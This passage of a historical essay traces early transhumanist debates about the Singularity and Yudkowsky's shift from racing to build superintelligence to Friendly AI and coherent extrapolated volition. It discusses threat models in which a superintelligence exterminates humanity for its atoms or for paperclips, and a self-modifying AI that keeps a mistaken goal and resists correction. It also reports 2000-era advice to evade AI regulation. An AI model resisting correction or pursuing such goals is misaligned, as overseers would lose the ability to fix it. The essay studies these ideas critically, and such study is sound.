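3. a tie between enhanced human intelligence and a gentle merging of people and machines into something like a single organism.

Hanson thought Vinge had not shown why growth should speed up so much. If growth depends on how fast the available processors run, it is hard to explain why economic progress sped up enormously over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed. It is also hard to explain why computers became vastly faster in the twentieth century without much effect on growth.

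Hal Finney, a programmer, answered that computers might still have been too small a part of the world's total thinking power to matter. On current trends, he said, they would dominate it within a few decades and might eventually exceed human brainpower billions of times over. Hanson replied that even then the economy would double perhaps every two years. That is very fast, since an economy growing at 3.5 per cent a year takes about twenty years to double, but Hanson wasn't sure it was fast enough to match what Vinge had described.

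Yudkowsky, who had turned 19 that month, had argued that once computers took over the research into faster computers, each step would take half as long as the one before. Hanson called this version of Good's intelligence explosion the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive growth.

Hanson used the historical record to test the assumption behind this, that more or faster minds shorten the doubling time. The human population had tripled since 1930, but computers had not improved three times as fast as a result. Over half a century the computer industry had employed more and more engineers without a proportionate gain, and he doubted that doubling their number next year would halve the time to the next generation of hardware.

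Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the passage as an introduction to the idea of positive feedback, not as a technical argument. His point was that once technology can improve intelligence, the rate of progress depends on how much progress has already happened, and such processes tend to run to extremes. He predicted that with computing power equal to a human brain and a Manhattan Project to help him, he could build a superhuman intelligence within five years, and that the Singularity would come between an hour and a year later. His stated reason was "Because I, personally, think I can do it."

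Hanson had asked for evidence about growth, but Yudkowsky responded with confidence in his own field. Yudkowsky noticed that everyone, himself included, tended to rely on their own field. In a parody of the King James Bible that he posted the same day, each prophet sees the Singularity in terms of his own profession, the economist finds it contrary to economics, and the truth is "known to none".

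Other members doubted the break for different reasons. Damien Sullivan argued that superhuman intelligence already existed in companies and markets, which build airliners that no single person fully understands. He thought linking minds directly would make such organisations more efficient without changing the type of process. Michael Lorrey compared the Singularity to a horizon that moves away as people approach it, since anyone who becomes more intelligent can also see further ahead. Vinge preferred his own word, "Singularity", because "horizon" suggested the kind of technical change that human minds had always been able to adjust to.

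Damien Broderick, an Australian writer whose book about the Singularity, *The Spike*, had come out the year before, contributed only a joke about geeks to Hanson's selection. Elsewhere he said that a runaway acceleration was likely, perhaps around 2050, and that people who found the subject too frightening to analyse would lose their chance to steer it. More was sceptical compared with many of his members. He expected a "surge" rather than a Singularity, because even a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of slower people and institutions.

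### Signs of fear

None of the fifteen posts argues that AI will kill people or that anyone should delay it. Three come close to describing a danger, and they can be grouped by the kind of reason behind them.

Finney's worry was the most serious, and it was about conflict between people. He foresaw "social shear", with some people pushing forward as fast as they could, some hanging back and others trying to hold society together. He used the word "unfortunately" about the way such strains resolve themselves.

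Vinge's concern was more personal. He pictured programs of human ability that could divide and merge, and saw "weird things being done to the notion of persistent identity". He found it hard to believe that "we" would simply be moving on to better things, since a person might not die and yet might no longer exist as the same individual.

Mitchell Porter joked that he had settled all the questions about the Singularity by flipping a coin. He reported that a superintelligence would not raise humans to its own level, but that whether it would leave them alone "remains uncertain". He did not say why the forecast mattered.

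Finney's other post was more optimistic. He accepted the comparison of humans to insects, but observed that butterflies know enough to avoid people, and that lice and cockroaches do well by living near them. He thought people might likewise predict enough about superhuman minds to get along. Lorrey similarly said there would always be "niches and reservations" for those who fell behind.

Outside the list, Bostrom gave a clearer warning in a 1998 comment on Vinge's paper. He thought that a superintelligence might accidentally end up with values its makers had not intended, and he did not find it implausible that one's sole purpose could be to turn the universe's matter into as many park benches as possible. But he found it hard to imagine why anyone would build such a thing, and he thought a superintelligence would have its creators' values unless someone made a serious mistake. He had described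 a way AI could cause a catastrophe, but he expressed very little alarm about it.

Hanson selected these posts to illustrate a debate about Vinge's concept, so they are poor evidence of how often members worried about AI. The list's early years are even harder to judge because subscribers had agreed to keep their discussions private.

### Did self-interest make them afraid?

Transhumanists may have feared AI because people who hope to live for centuries have more to lose from human extinction than people who expect to live to 80. Yudkowsky himself later remarked that some transhumanist ethics are selfish at root.

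The documents support the first half of this explanation. Members had a large personal stake in the future, and they said so. The second half does not follow, because the main threat to an Extropian's life was old age, and AI was one possible way to overcome it. More wrote in 1998 that he looked forward to becoming a superintelligence himself, if he survived until then.

Self-interest could favour either launching advanced AI now or waiting, depending on a person's age. Suppose that a launch today has a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone, that twenty years of safety work would reduce this to 5 per cent, and that success means a very long life for anyone still alive. Someone aged 30 might have a 95 per cent chance of living another twenty years, so waiting gives them about a 90 per cent chance (0.95 × 0.95) of the long life, compared with 80 per cent if the launch happens now. Someone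 aged 60 might have only a 60 per cent chance of surviving the twenty years, so waiting gives them a 57 per cent chance, and they should want the launch today.

Cryonics changes the older person's answer if they trust it. If freezing offered a 70 per cent chance of eventual revival, waiting would give them about 84 per cent. Most scientists would consider the 70 per cent figure far too optimistic, but a convinced cryonicist can reasonably be patient about AI. The risk estimate matters even more. If launching today carried only a 2 per cent risk, waiting would be a bad choice for the 30-year-old too.

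Most of the Extropian texts do not estimate the risk. They treat advanced technology as the remedy for death and say that people should develop it carefully. Members who selfishly wanted to survive could have begun to fear AI once they believed the risk was high, without any change in their values. In 1998 the members in Hanson's selection were still arguing about whether the event would happen.

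### Pearce, Bostrom and the World Transhumanist Association

In 1998 Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, which gave transhumanists an international body with its own conferences and journal. The Extropy Institute was still active, although Farman says the association came out of the Institute's dissolution. More signed the 1998 Principles as the Institute's president, and the Institute issued another version in 2003. The association also had room for different politics. Its later president, the sociologist James Hughes, preferred a regulated, liberal democratic transhumanism and tried to distance the movement from Silicon Valley's billionaires.

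Pearce was a utilitarian. In *The Hedonistic Imperative*, which he published online in 1995, he argued that humans should use genetic engineering and nanotechnology to abolish suffering in all sentient life, including animals. This goal was very different from More's programme of individual self-improvement. With Pearce's work, utilitarianism had entered transhumanism before 2000.

But Pearce's utilitarianism gave no particular reason to fear AI catastrophe. He was a negative utilitarian, who put reducing suffering ahead of increasing happiness. Critics of that view have long objected that it seems to imply that we should painlessly destroy the world, since nobody would be left to suffer. Pearce himself proposed redesigning living things to flourish without pain, and he did not base his argument on the number of people who might one day exist.

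Transhumanists also asked what people might owe to machines. *The History of AI Rights Research* (Harris, 2022) groups transhumanism with effective altruism and longtermism as one source of the idea that artificial beings could deserve moral consideration. That idea underlies the argument that a utilitarian might accept a civilisation of machines.

By 1998 Bostrom, who would later help make the utilitarian case against extinction, was working closely with Pearce, a committed utilitarian, in a movement that had been discussing superhuman machines for years. Their shared association does not show that Bostrom got his ethics from Pearce, since a philosopher trained in the 1990s could have encountered utilitarianism in many other places.

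## The Singularity Institute's first aim, to build superhuman AI quickly, 1996 to 2001

Two years before the Extropians discussed Vinge, Yudkowsky was already urging people to reach the Singularity quickly. In *Sites*, Yudkowsky (1996), then 17, told them on 18 November 1996 that he had put two pages on the web that he thought would interest every human on Earth. One was an essay, "Staring into the Singularity". By his own summary, he wrote it to drive home how incomprehensible beings smarter than humans would be, and to explain why it was futile to discuss life after the Singularity. He also offered readers an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

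The essay's opening lines, which Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, quotes, contain the argument about ever-faster computers that Hanson later criticised.

Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, described interim goals as the goals people and early AIs would act on until a superintelligence knew, instead of guessing, what was really worth doing. He said he did not have "the vaguest idea" what that would turn out to be, though he thought the conscious experience of pleasure was probably the most plausible candidate. Hedonistic utilitarians believe that pleasure is what is worth pursuing, but Yudkowsky mentioned it only as a guess at what a superintelligence might discover.

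He urged everyone to hurry towards superhuman AI, though he knew that it could end badly. In the same essay he reduced humanity's prospects to three questions about superintelligences: whether they would need our atoms, whether they would consider humans valuable, and, if so, whether they would upgrade people by force. If they needed atoms and did not value humans, he wrote, "we're dead". He saw excellent arguments on both sides of each question, and said that the arguments changed every month.

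Yudkowsky saw little point in designing an AI to value humans, because he thought that goals imposed by programmers would not last. A self-improving mind would rewrite its own design many times, and he thought that a goal with no justification would eventually be lost permanently in one of these revisions, while a goal supported by reasons would survive. He treated moral questions as questions of truth, which a more intelligent mind would answer better. He gave an 85 per cent chance that the AI would reach a point after which the reasoned goals were certain to win. He thought the idea that people could give a superintelligence lasting goals of their own choosing was improbable and very dangerous, and he warned readers not to try it.

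The argument rests on a weak assumption, that an AI will keep a goal only if the goal has a justification. An AI whose only goal is to produce park benches, as in Bostrom's example from the same year, would judge each proposed change to its design by how many park benches would result, so it would have no reason to adopt a change that removed that goal.

Yudkowsky also needed a reason to think that AI would go far beyond human level. Max More accepted that people would build human-level AI but doubted that it would then rapidly advance much further. Yudkowsky answered that a more intelligent AI can write more efficient code for itself, which makes it more intelligent on the same hardware. As with Good's intelligence explosion, the result depends on how each gain compares with the last. If a gain of 10 units leads to a further 8, then 6.4 and so on, the AI gains 50 units in all and stalls.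 If 10 leads to 11, then 12.1 and so on, the gains keep growing. Yudkowsky expected an AI to stall somewhere below human level until it understood its own architecture, and then to quickly surpass us.

Yudkowsky himself pointed out good evidence for More's view. All humans have roughly the same intelligence, and that level might be a limit for every mind. But he argued that people do not design their own brains, so a limit on what genes can build is weak evidence about a mind that can rewrite itself. He conceded several times that More could be right.

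### The race against nanotechnology

By the end of the 1990s, Yudkowsky had a reason for building superhuman AI quickly that did not depend on discovering the meaning of life. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he published a long plan on 1 January 2000 and posted it to three mailing lists, including the Extropians'. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) described it as a way of changing the future rather than predicting it, and said he intended to spend his life making it real.

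He defined success as the existence of "at least one transhuman" strong enough to avert disaster and lead the way onwards. He defined failure as any event that killed all intelligent life in the Solar System and so permanently prevented the Singularity. A widespread war with billions of deaths would "probably" count as at least a partial failure.

These definitions separated permanent failure from merely terrible events two years before Bostrom's paper on existential risk. They suggest that the ranking of extinction far above other disasters did not begin with utilitarian calculations about future lives. Yudkowsky based the distinction on whether the Singularity could still happen afterwards, and he did not mention how many people extinction would prevent from living.

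He thought that nanotechnology was the most likely cause of extinction. He estimated when each technology would arrive if work continued at its current pace and none of the others came first. He put AI at 2020 and the uploading of minds at 2040. He had given nanotechnology an even chance of arriving by 2012, but after a run of reported breakthroughs and large investments he moved the date to 2010 or earlier. That put nanotechnology about ten years ahead of AI and thirty years ahead of uploading. He thought AI research could make up the ten years, because it was easy to invest in and speed up, but that uploading research could not make up the thirty.

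The plan was to build a seed AI, a machine that starts below human level and improves its own design, by 2010 and preferably by 2005. Yudkowsky stressed that these dates were a deadline, not a prediction. He wrote that he could not count on finishing by 2005 or on having until 2020 to finish.

He accepted that Drexler's runaway replicators could wipe out humanity, but he considered deliberate war with nanotechnology far more likely and far more deadly. He expected such a war to end the world if nobody intervened. He thought powerful organisations would develop the technology's military uses as fast as they could, keep it from everyone else, and use it at once for blackmail or attack. He also thought the world had got through the Cold War partly because nuclear weapons had limitations that the new weapons would lack.

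He acknowledged that the evidence for this was thin. He had known about the prospect of nanotechnology since he was eleven, but still found it difficult to picture how it would lead to war, and he could find no account of the stages the technology would pass through or what it could do at each one. Both of his target dates passed without a nanotechnological war or a seed AI.

If the forecast is right, the argument for building AI first holds even if AI is dangerous. Suppose that nanotechnology has a 30 per cent chance of killing everyone and superhuman AI a 20 per cent chance, and that an AI that turns out well would prevent the war. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both, and its chance of survival is 56 per cent (0.7 × 0.8). If AI comes first, humanity's chance of survival is 80 per cent. Even if the risk from AI is 50 per cent, humanity's chance is better with AI first,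 at 50 per cent rather than 35 per cent.

Rushing becomes the worse choice if haste makes the AI more dangerous. If a careful project has a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone and a hurried one 50 per cent, humanity has a 56 per cent chance of surviving if it takes care and risks the war, and a 50 per cent chance if it rushes to build the AI first. But Yudkowsky believed in 1998 that a superintelligence would work out its own goals whatever its makers intended, so he had little reason to expect care to matter. He wrote in the *Plan* that we could not "afford to be picky, at all, about what kind of Singularity we get".

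### Expected value without a count of lives

In an appendix, Yudkowsky gave a formal method for choosing between actions. The decision-maker scores each possible future by how far it fulfils a goal, then chooses the action with the highest expected value. In his example, one action leads to nanotechnological war with a probability of 30 per cent and to the Singularity with a probability of 50 per cent, while for another the probabilities are 20 and 45 per cent.

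He did not finish the calculation, and the answer depends on the values people put in. If the Singularity is worth 100 and the war is worth −100, the first action scores 20 (50 − 30) and the second scores 25 (45 − 20), so the safer action is better. If the war is worth only −40, the scores are 38 and 37, and the riskier action is better.

This is expected value reasoning about human extinction, which Yudkowsky published three years before Bostrom's utilitarian paper. It is consequentialist but not utilitarian, because the goal can be anything. He admitted that he had never done the arithmetic. He used the method to derive rules of thumb, and thought it was unsuitable for a decision if small changes in the estimates altered the answer. The first rule on his list was "Don't toast the planet; don't lose permanently."

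He stated his values most clearly when discussing what to do if nanotechnology arrived first. He wanted to launch survival stations into space, with enough people to grow into a society of acceptable size. He wrote that preserving the species had to come first and that the survival of individuals, "including ourselves", had to be secondary, though he did not expect the two aims to conflict directly. His reason was that if any intelligence survived in the Solar System, somebody would sooner or later write an AI.

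Yudkowsky's reasoning here, which did not count lives, was much like that in his deleted 2023 message about a "viable reproductive population". In 2000, however, he wanted a remnant of humanity to survive partly so that it could build superhuman AI.

### Preparing for opposition

In the practical parts of the *Plan*, Yudkowsky aimed to build AI quickly and showed no wish to restrain it. He wanted programmers around the world to share the work, as they had with the operating system Linux. They would develop an AI architecture that anyone could use, companies would adopt it to make software cheaper to write, and the resulting industry would speed up the research. He wrote that the easiest and safest path included no interference from politicians and no fad television programmes about the Singularity, and he hoped that people hostile to technology would be worrying about something else.

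He told supporters to resist attempts to regulate AI, and to evade any regulations if resistance failed. He said they should keep copies of their work in several countries and be prepared to move the project to Australia or, if necessary, China. If there were a complete ban, which he thought unlikely in the United States, they should be ready to go underground, with contributors submitting encrypted code and hiding their identities.

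He also advised writers seeking publicity to show newcomers the exciting parts first and leave the complicated discussion of risk for later. He told them to mention the project's altruistic side in articles because it would attract readers who already knew about the technology. He ruled out lying and told writers to appeal only to emotions that they used themselves. This advice matters when reading his own moral appeals, because he chose their order and emphasis to win recruits, though by his own rule he should have meant them.

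### The reasons in *The Singularitarian Principles*

On the same day, 1 January 2000, Yudkowsky published *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000), a shorter statement of what advocates of the Singularity had in common. It defined a Singularitarian as someone who believes that creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and works to that end. Yudkowsky deliberately redefined the word, which had previously meant someone who thought that technological progress would cause a singularity.

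He revised the text on 19 April 2001 and evidently wrote some of it after the first edition, including a remark about the "invention of Friendly AI", meaning AI whose goals stay benevolent towards humans as it improves itself. The revised text is therefore firm evidence of what he thought almost nine months after the institute's founding, but weaker evidence of what he thought in January 2000.

Yudkowsky offered his readers several reasons to support the cause, including self-interest. Many readers came from transhumanist circles, so he was careful not to criticise selfishness. He told them that they could be "in it for the godhood", meaning the chance to become superhuman themselves, provided they believed that godhood was open to everyone else as well. Similarly, anyone who expected the Singularity to exterminate humanity had to accept that it would exterminate them too. He was setting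 conditions on other people's motives, so the passage is poor evidence that he wanted godhood for himself.

He came closest to explaining his motives when he wrote about death and suffering. He wrote that 150,000 humans die every day and that most of the survivors live "lives of quiet desperation". He listed child abuse, poverty, torture and tyranny among the evils he was working to end permanently, and said he had first become involved because he hoped to heal the planet. He wrote this within a few years of the events, which makes it better evidence than a memoir, though he was also writing to recruit.

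Yudkowsky listed the 150,000 deaths a day among other wrongs, and a person does not have to be a utilitarian to be appalled by them. But the figure can also be used to estimate how much harm a delay in building superhuman AI would do. At that rate about 55 million people die each year, a little under 1 per cent of the six billion then alive. If superhuman AI would end death, those 55 million people would die because of a year's delay. For somebody who counts only people already alive, the delay is therefore worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least about one percentage point.

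So the institute began with an argument from the number of lives at stake, or at least the material for one, and it favoured building the AI sooner. It became a strong argument for caution only when Bostrom added the people who might live in the future, in 2003. Yudkowsky's passage covered only people who were alive or soon would be. Near that passage he promised growth that would last longer than "ten-to-the-billionth years", but he was describing how long each person might live, not how many people there might be.

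His "survivalist reason" concerns the species and rests on his forecast about nanotechnology. Sooner or later, he argued, somebody would create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and people could choose only which came first. He preferred the superintelligence because an intelligent being can have a conscience, so "we can rely on it not being blindly destructive". That assurance covers only blind destruction. A superintelligence that wanted our atoms for some other purpose would destroy us knowingly, and Yudkowsky had allowed for this in 1998.

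He supported the survivalist reason by arguing that humanity could not go on forever with minds like ours. Even without AI research, he thought, evolution would produce superintelligence within a million years, and in a few hundred billion years the universe would become unliveable unless some intelligence intervened. He also argued that if any earlier species had managed to continue with minds like ours, it would have spread through the universe and reached Earth. He admitted that he could think of no future for an intelligent species, including a successful Singularity, that explained why we see no other intelligent life.

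His next reason was his family. He wrote that delay would not change humanity's basic choices but would condemn many people then living to die of old age. All four of his grandparents were alive, and he wanted them to stay that way until the Singularity. This reason is similar to his wish to survive himself, and like the number of people who die each day, it favours speed. His premise that delay changes nothing fundamental is doubtful, because people might use the extra time to learn how to make the AI safe.

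Yudkowsky imagined a "Shiva-Singularity", named after the Hindu god associated with destruction, in which we somehow knew for certain that any superintelligence would exterminate humanity, including him. Even then, he thought, creating one might be a goal that all of humanity could share, because dying to create something better seemed less pointless than dying of old age or in a nanotechnological war. He called this outcome much less attractive than one in which humans lived on and kept growing. Elsewhere in the same text he suggested that if superintelligences broke us up for spare atoms, they might be right, and we would agree if we understood.

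This willingness to accept extinction fits none of the four kinds of reason. It contradicts any concern for the species as such, and it resembles Moravec's calm about being replaced by our "artificial progeny". A utilitarian might accept the same outcome if the successors lived happily enough, but Yudkowsky said only that they would be better and did not mention their happiness.

His deepest reason does not fit the four kinds either. He believed that nobody yet understood the ultimate grounds for choosing one thing over another, just as a Neanderthal could not have followed a modern philosophical argument. He was convinced that at least one argument as deep as any he knew remained undiscovered, and he called this "the ultimate reason I'm a Singularitarian". The "Interim Meaning Of Life" from 1996 rests on the same idea. He wanted a greater mind partly so that it could find out what was worth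 wanting, which is why he could be certain about building it while remaining vague about what it would do.

### The founding of the institute, July 2000

The *Plan* had called for a nonprofit organisation to pay programmers and accept donations. Yudkowsky guessed that it would need about $100,000 to begin, with $300,000 available to ensure it lasted three years, and he hoped that Silicon Valley millionaires would eventually support it. He did not want to found it himself, because he wanted to write the AI and thought other people had the right personality for running an organisation.

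The money and organising ability came through the Extropians' list, where Yudkowsky had met Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur. According to Timelines, Atkins, Sabine Atkins (then Sabine Stoeckel) and Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000. It was based in Atlanta, Georgia, until it moved to California in 2005. It began accepting donations in April 2001, after receiving tax-exempt status.

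For roughly its first six years, the institute gave its main purpose on its tax returns as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". This supports the view that the founders set out to build superintelligence, though "Friendly" implies some thought about what the AI would do to people. Charities file these returns after the year they cover, so the wording may date from 2001, when Yudkowsky was publishing his first drafts on Friendly AI, and may not reflect what the three founders agreed in July 2000.

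In the first weeks, Yudkowsky wrote nothing about danger from the AI itself. By 1 September 2000 he had marked large parts of the *Plan* as obsolete. The institute no longer expected to need an AI industry and did not plan to share its code with the world. A private research team would design a seed AI in three stages. Yudkowsky explained that he now understood seed AI better and thought it might take fewer resources than he had believed. He kept the old strategy as a fallback in case the problem proved harder. He gave up open development because he thought he had found a shorter route, not because of the safety concerns that people would cite in later debates to argue for secrecy.

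One early project from the *Plan*, a programming language called Flare that Yudkowsky had proposed as a step towards AI, went into development in July 2001. The institute cancelled it in 2003. The EA Forum's reference entry on the institute, titled *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* after its present name, describes a very different mission of developing formal tools that would make AI systems safer and more reliable "when they are developed".

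### Bill Joy's alternative

In April 2000, three months before the founding, a much better-known person, Sun Microsystems cofounder Bill Joy, published a warning about similar technologies in *Wired*. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology were threatening to make humans "an endangered species". He traced his unease to meeting Kurzweil by chance in a hotel bar at a technology conference in the autumn of 1998.

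Joy was afraid of misuse as well as accidents. Barker's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* reproduces a passage in which Joy wrote that these technologies could produce new classes of accidents and abuses, and that the abuses were, for the first time, widely within reach. He proposed giving up the most dangerous technologies. His stated reason, like Yudkowsky's "survivalist reason", combined the survival of humanity with a forecast. Both thought nanotechnology might kill everyone, but Joy wanted people to stop, while Yudkowsky wanted to build superhuman AI first, which Joy also feared.

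Yudkowsky gave four reasons in the *Principles* for not trying to delay nanotechnology. If the western democracies banned it, rogue states or terrorists would develop it. For every person who loved AI and feared nanotechnology, there was probably another who felt the reverse, and if each tried to suppress the other's work, both would lose to people with less foresight. A ban on nanotechnology would also soon spread to AI. His last reason was ethical. People tell themselves that the end justifies the means, but the end often fails to arrive, and he did not trust himself to know better than the researchers he would be stopping. This last reason limits the expected value method in the *Plan*, although he based it on human fallibility and not on anyone's rights.

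The weakest of the four is the claim that somebody worse would develop the technology anyway. Yudkowsky supported efforts to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, so he accepted that governments can sometimes restrict a dangerous technology. But he thought that trying to prevent its development, rather than its spread, was suicide. He may be right if rivals can work in secret, but that is a reason to speed up AI only if the rivals are close.

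Kurzweil (2000) replied to Joy that October. He too thought that people could not prevent these developments, but he called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight, which Yudkowsky had planned to avoid. Kurzweil also observed that Joy's warnings were not entirely new and had attracted so much attention because of Joy's credibility.

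## The turn from speed to safety, 2001 to 2006

In 2000 Yudkowsky wanted a superintelligence as soon as possible. By 2004 he was writing that most people who tried to build one would kill everybody. He explained the change in a series of blog posts in 2008, but he also gave good reasons not to rely on them too heavily. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, which a later repost dates to 25 September 2008, he admitted that he couldn't stand reading his old writing, that people who were there had already corrected his memory once, and that he wasn't sure what order things had happened in, "let alone what year". He wrote the posts as lessons in clear thinking, and such lessons work better if his younger self looks foolish. His writings from 2001, 2004 and 2006 are a useful check on his later account.

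### Why he had trusted a superintelligence

In the 1990s Yudkowsky had expected a superintelligence to work out what was worth doing better than people could. The website Read the Sequences reprints the 2008 posts, and in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* he reconstructed his argument as he had made it in 1997:

1. Either life has a meaning or it does not.
2. If it has none, every outcome is worth zero, so this possibility makes no difference to an expected value calculation.
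3. People should therefore act as if life has a meaning, even though they don't know what it is.
4. Humans have failed to settle the question, so they need a superintelligence to answer it.
5. Anyone who objects that the superintelligence would wipe out humanity must think either that this would be right, or that nothing is right, in which case building it isn't wrong.

Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that life has a meaning, and that if it does, building the machine is worth 10 and not building it is worth 4. The expected values are 6 and 2.4, since the other 40 per cent adds nothing to either. But the argument leaves out a third case, in which no moral truth binds every possible mind and people still care a great deal about staying alive. If that case has the remaining 40 per cent probability, and people value their own extermination at −100, the expected value of building the machine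 falls to −34.

Yudkowsky gave much the same diagnosis in 2008. He said he had wrongly assumed that an argument able to compel any mind was the same thing as what humans mean by "right".

### A donor who would rather not die

Yudkowsky's doubts began in 2000, according to *That Tiny Note of Discord*. It occurred to him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. By his own premises this hardly mattered, because if nothing was right, neither was respecting people's preferences. But those people would have a motive to support a rival project that respected their wishes, and he hated the idea of a fight over the Singularity. He also thought of Brian Atkins, who was funding the institute and would probably prefer not to die. Yudkowsky felt that someone who helps you out of altruism should not have cause to regret it.

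The first motive was therefore ethical, but it was a concern for honesty towards a donor, and the interest at stake was one man's wish to stay alive. Yudkowsky thought he was fixing a small flaw in a sound theory. In 2008 he said that the fix mattered, whatever his reasons for it, because it made him think in technical detail for the first time about how to put a morality into a machine.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), written much closer to the events, supports the date. In it, Yudkowsky wrote that he had made a huge philosophical blunder about morality at sixteen and had not acknowledged the problem until he was twenty, which he turned in September 1999. But he remembered the first step differently, as the thought that the programmers might not get the AI's morality right on the first try.

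### *Creating Friendly AI*, 2001

The institute published his solution, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), on 15 June 2001, after circulating several drafts. *Creating Friendly AI* defined Friendly AI as "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by systems that can make plans in the real world, no matter how far they later surpass human level. Yudkowsky rejected methods that relied on keeping the AI stupid or feeding it false beliefs, because they would fail as it improved. He also told designers to assume that nobody could constrain it by force. Vinge had likewise argued that locking a machine up would not work, and had lost hope of controlling one. But Yudkowsky concluded that the AI itself needed the right goals.

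In Eliezer Yudkowsky's view, an AI would not become selfish or rebellious merely by becoming more intelligent. Humans are selfish, retaliate and resent their rulers because evolution shaped them that way, and he argued that people who expect an AI to rebel are projecting these traits onto a mind with a different history. By the same reasoning, there are no grounds to expect an AI to be kind. He considered a sceptic's story in which an AI asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, turns the whole Solar System into computing material and exterminates humanity in the process. He observed that everyone who hears the story knows at once that this is unfriendly, but they know it because of complex machinery in their own heads. If an AI fully understood that machinery, its designers might not need to compromise.

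He also wanted the AI to look for the purpose behind the rules people give it. He imagined a planet where two political factions fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents, so a Friendly traffic controller should find out which side results in fewer and use that one.

Self-modification makes this harder. A machine that can rewrite itself will tend to keep its goal, as Bostrom's park-bench AI would. Yudkowsky later compared this to Gandhi refusing a pill that would make him want to kill people. A benevolent goal should therefore last, but so should a slightly mistaken one, and the machine would resist anybody who tried to correct it. Yudkowsky's answer, as Burden et al. describe it, was to give the AI the primary goal of becoming more Friendly and have it refine its idea of Friendliness through experience. Ideally, he thought, an AI would do the Friendly thing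 even if all its programmers had been wrong about what that was.

In this text he described the stakes as "simply, the future of humanity" and said that the consequences of success or failure grew the further ahead one looked. He was concerned with survival and the long term, but did not estimate there how many lives were at stake.

Yudkowsky's plans were still hasty in 2001. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he recalled that he had thought of Friendly AI that year as a contingency plan for the "unlikely event" that life turned out to be meaningless, and that he still wanted the Singularity Institute to start programming as soon as it had the money. *Creating Friendly AI* is consistent with this, since its table of contents marks regulation and the relinquishment of technology with minus signs and "selective support" with a plus. He also recalled that he still believed in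 sharing information fully in 2001, which is harder to reconcile with the institute's decision, made by September 2000, to use a private team and keep its code to itself.

### The reversal of 2002

At this stage Yudkowsky recommended Friendly AI as a precaution. He thought designers who didn't know how one design would behave should use another that they knew was safe. But he was not sure that a superintelligence could turn everything within its reach into paperclips.

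He became sure while trying to write a science fiction story whose plot involved a physical effect that forced a particular outcome, with no mind behind it. He already knew that human intelligence and natural selection produce very improbable results, and this third example made him see what all three had in common. He called each an optimization process, meaning anything that squeezes the future into a narrow range of possibilities. An AI of this kind needs a model linking actions to outcomes and a ranking of the outcomes. The model does not restrict the ranking, so if the ranking puts paperclips first, the AI will steer the world towards paperclips as competently as towards anything else.

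He then re-examined his 1997 design and decided that, as far as it was coherent at all, it would have wiped out humanity and turned everything it could reach into generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run. This is probably because a machine preparing for a goal it has yet to discover will collect whatever is useful for any goal, and will go on collecting if there is no goal to discover.

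One commenter, Roko, pointed out that minds need not be maximisers with a fixed ranking, and said he had seen no evidence that self-improving minds tend to become maximisers. Yudkowsky replied that he did not regard humans as maximisers either, but that the insight still held. Roko's point weakens the claim that every advanced AI would pursue one goal ruthlessly. It gives much less support to the older belief that an intelligent machine would discover the right goal for itself.

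In late 2002, according to *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky realised that he had to stop and say "I'm not ready." This was hard in a field where people respect working code and funded projects. He compared his earlier self to a teenager who does not wear a seat belt because death isn't quite real to him. Yudkowsky always wore a seat belt because he knew that he could die, but he had not felt that the future, which he valued far more than his own life, could be lost too. Even after he accepted that nanotechnology might wipe out humanity, he assumed that if people survived long enough to build a superintelligence, it would turn out well.

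Other AI researchers told him that if careful people slowed down, careless people would finish first. He had made a similar argument for haste in 2000, when the threat he had in mind was nanotechnology rather than a rival AI project. He answered that even the best project in the field can kill everyone. This answer is decisive if all the projects would fail, because winning the race then gains nothing. But if the careful team has a real chance of success and its rivals have none, speed still has some value.

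The change was therefore mostly technical. In both 2000 and 2002 Yudkowsky wanted to avoid the permanent loss of intelligent life, but by 2002 he believed that his own project would have caused it. The new belief also changed his metaethics, his view of what moral claims are about. In the *Singularitarian Principles* he had allowed that superintelligences might be right to break people up for spare atoms. Once he thought that a machine would pursue whatever ranking its makers gave it, he had no reason to treat its decisions as evidence about right and wrong. His 2008 posts about the reversal do not mention adopting utilitarianism, or changing his mind because of the number of future people.

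The exact year is less certain. A commenter on *My Naturalistic Awakening* thought that most of this happened about a year earlier, and remembered "intense relief" when *Creating Friendly AI* came out in late 2000 or early 2001. The commenter saw the decision to design the AI's goals at all as the important turn.

The institute stopped treating speed as a good in itself, but it still intended to build AI. In 2004 Yudkowsky hoped to raise the money, solve the technical problems and launch a superintelligence before anyone else did.

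### *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, 2004

If an AI will not discover the right goals unaided, someone has to decide what to give it. Yudkowsky did not think the programmers, whom he called "ordinary shmucks", deserved a larger vote than anyone else. He proposed instead that the AI should work out the coherent extrapolated volition of humankind, which is roughly what people would want if they:

- **knew more.** Fred asks for box A because he thinks there is a diamond in it. The diamond is in box B, so in one sense Fred wants box B.
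- **thought faster.** Someone plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but after another week's thought would see and prefer a much simpler way.
- **were more the people they wished they were.** Fred wants to murder Steve out of hatred, yet believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. Helping Fred does not include killing Steve.
- **had grown up further together.** The AI should consider how people would develop by talking and living with one another, and not how each would turn out alone in a padded cell.

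The AI would act only where the results agreed. Yudkowsky wanted it to be cautious when a person's future wishes were unpredictable, contradictory or incomprehensible to their present self. It should listen more readily to a distant future self who says "stop" than to one who says "do this". If humanity's wishes proved too chaotic to work out, the AI should shut down safely.

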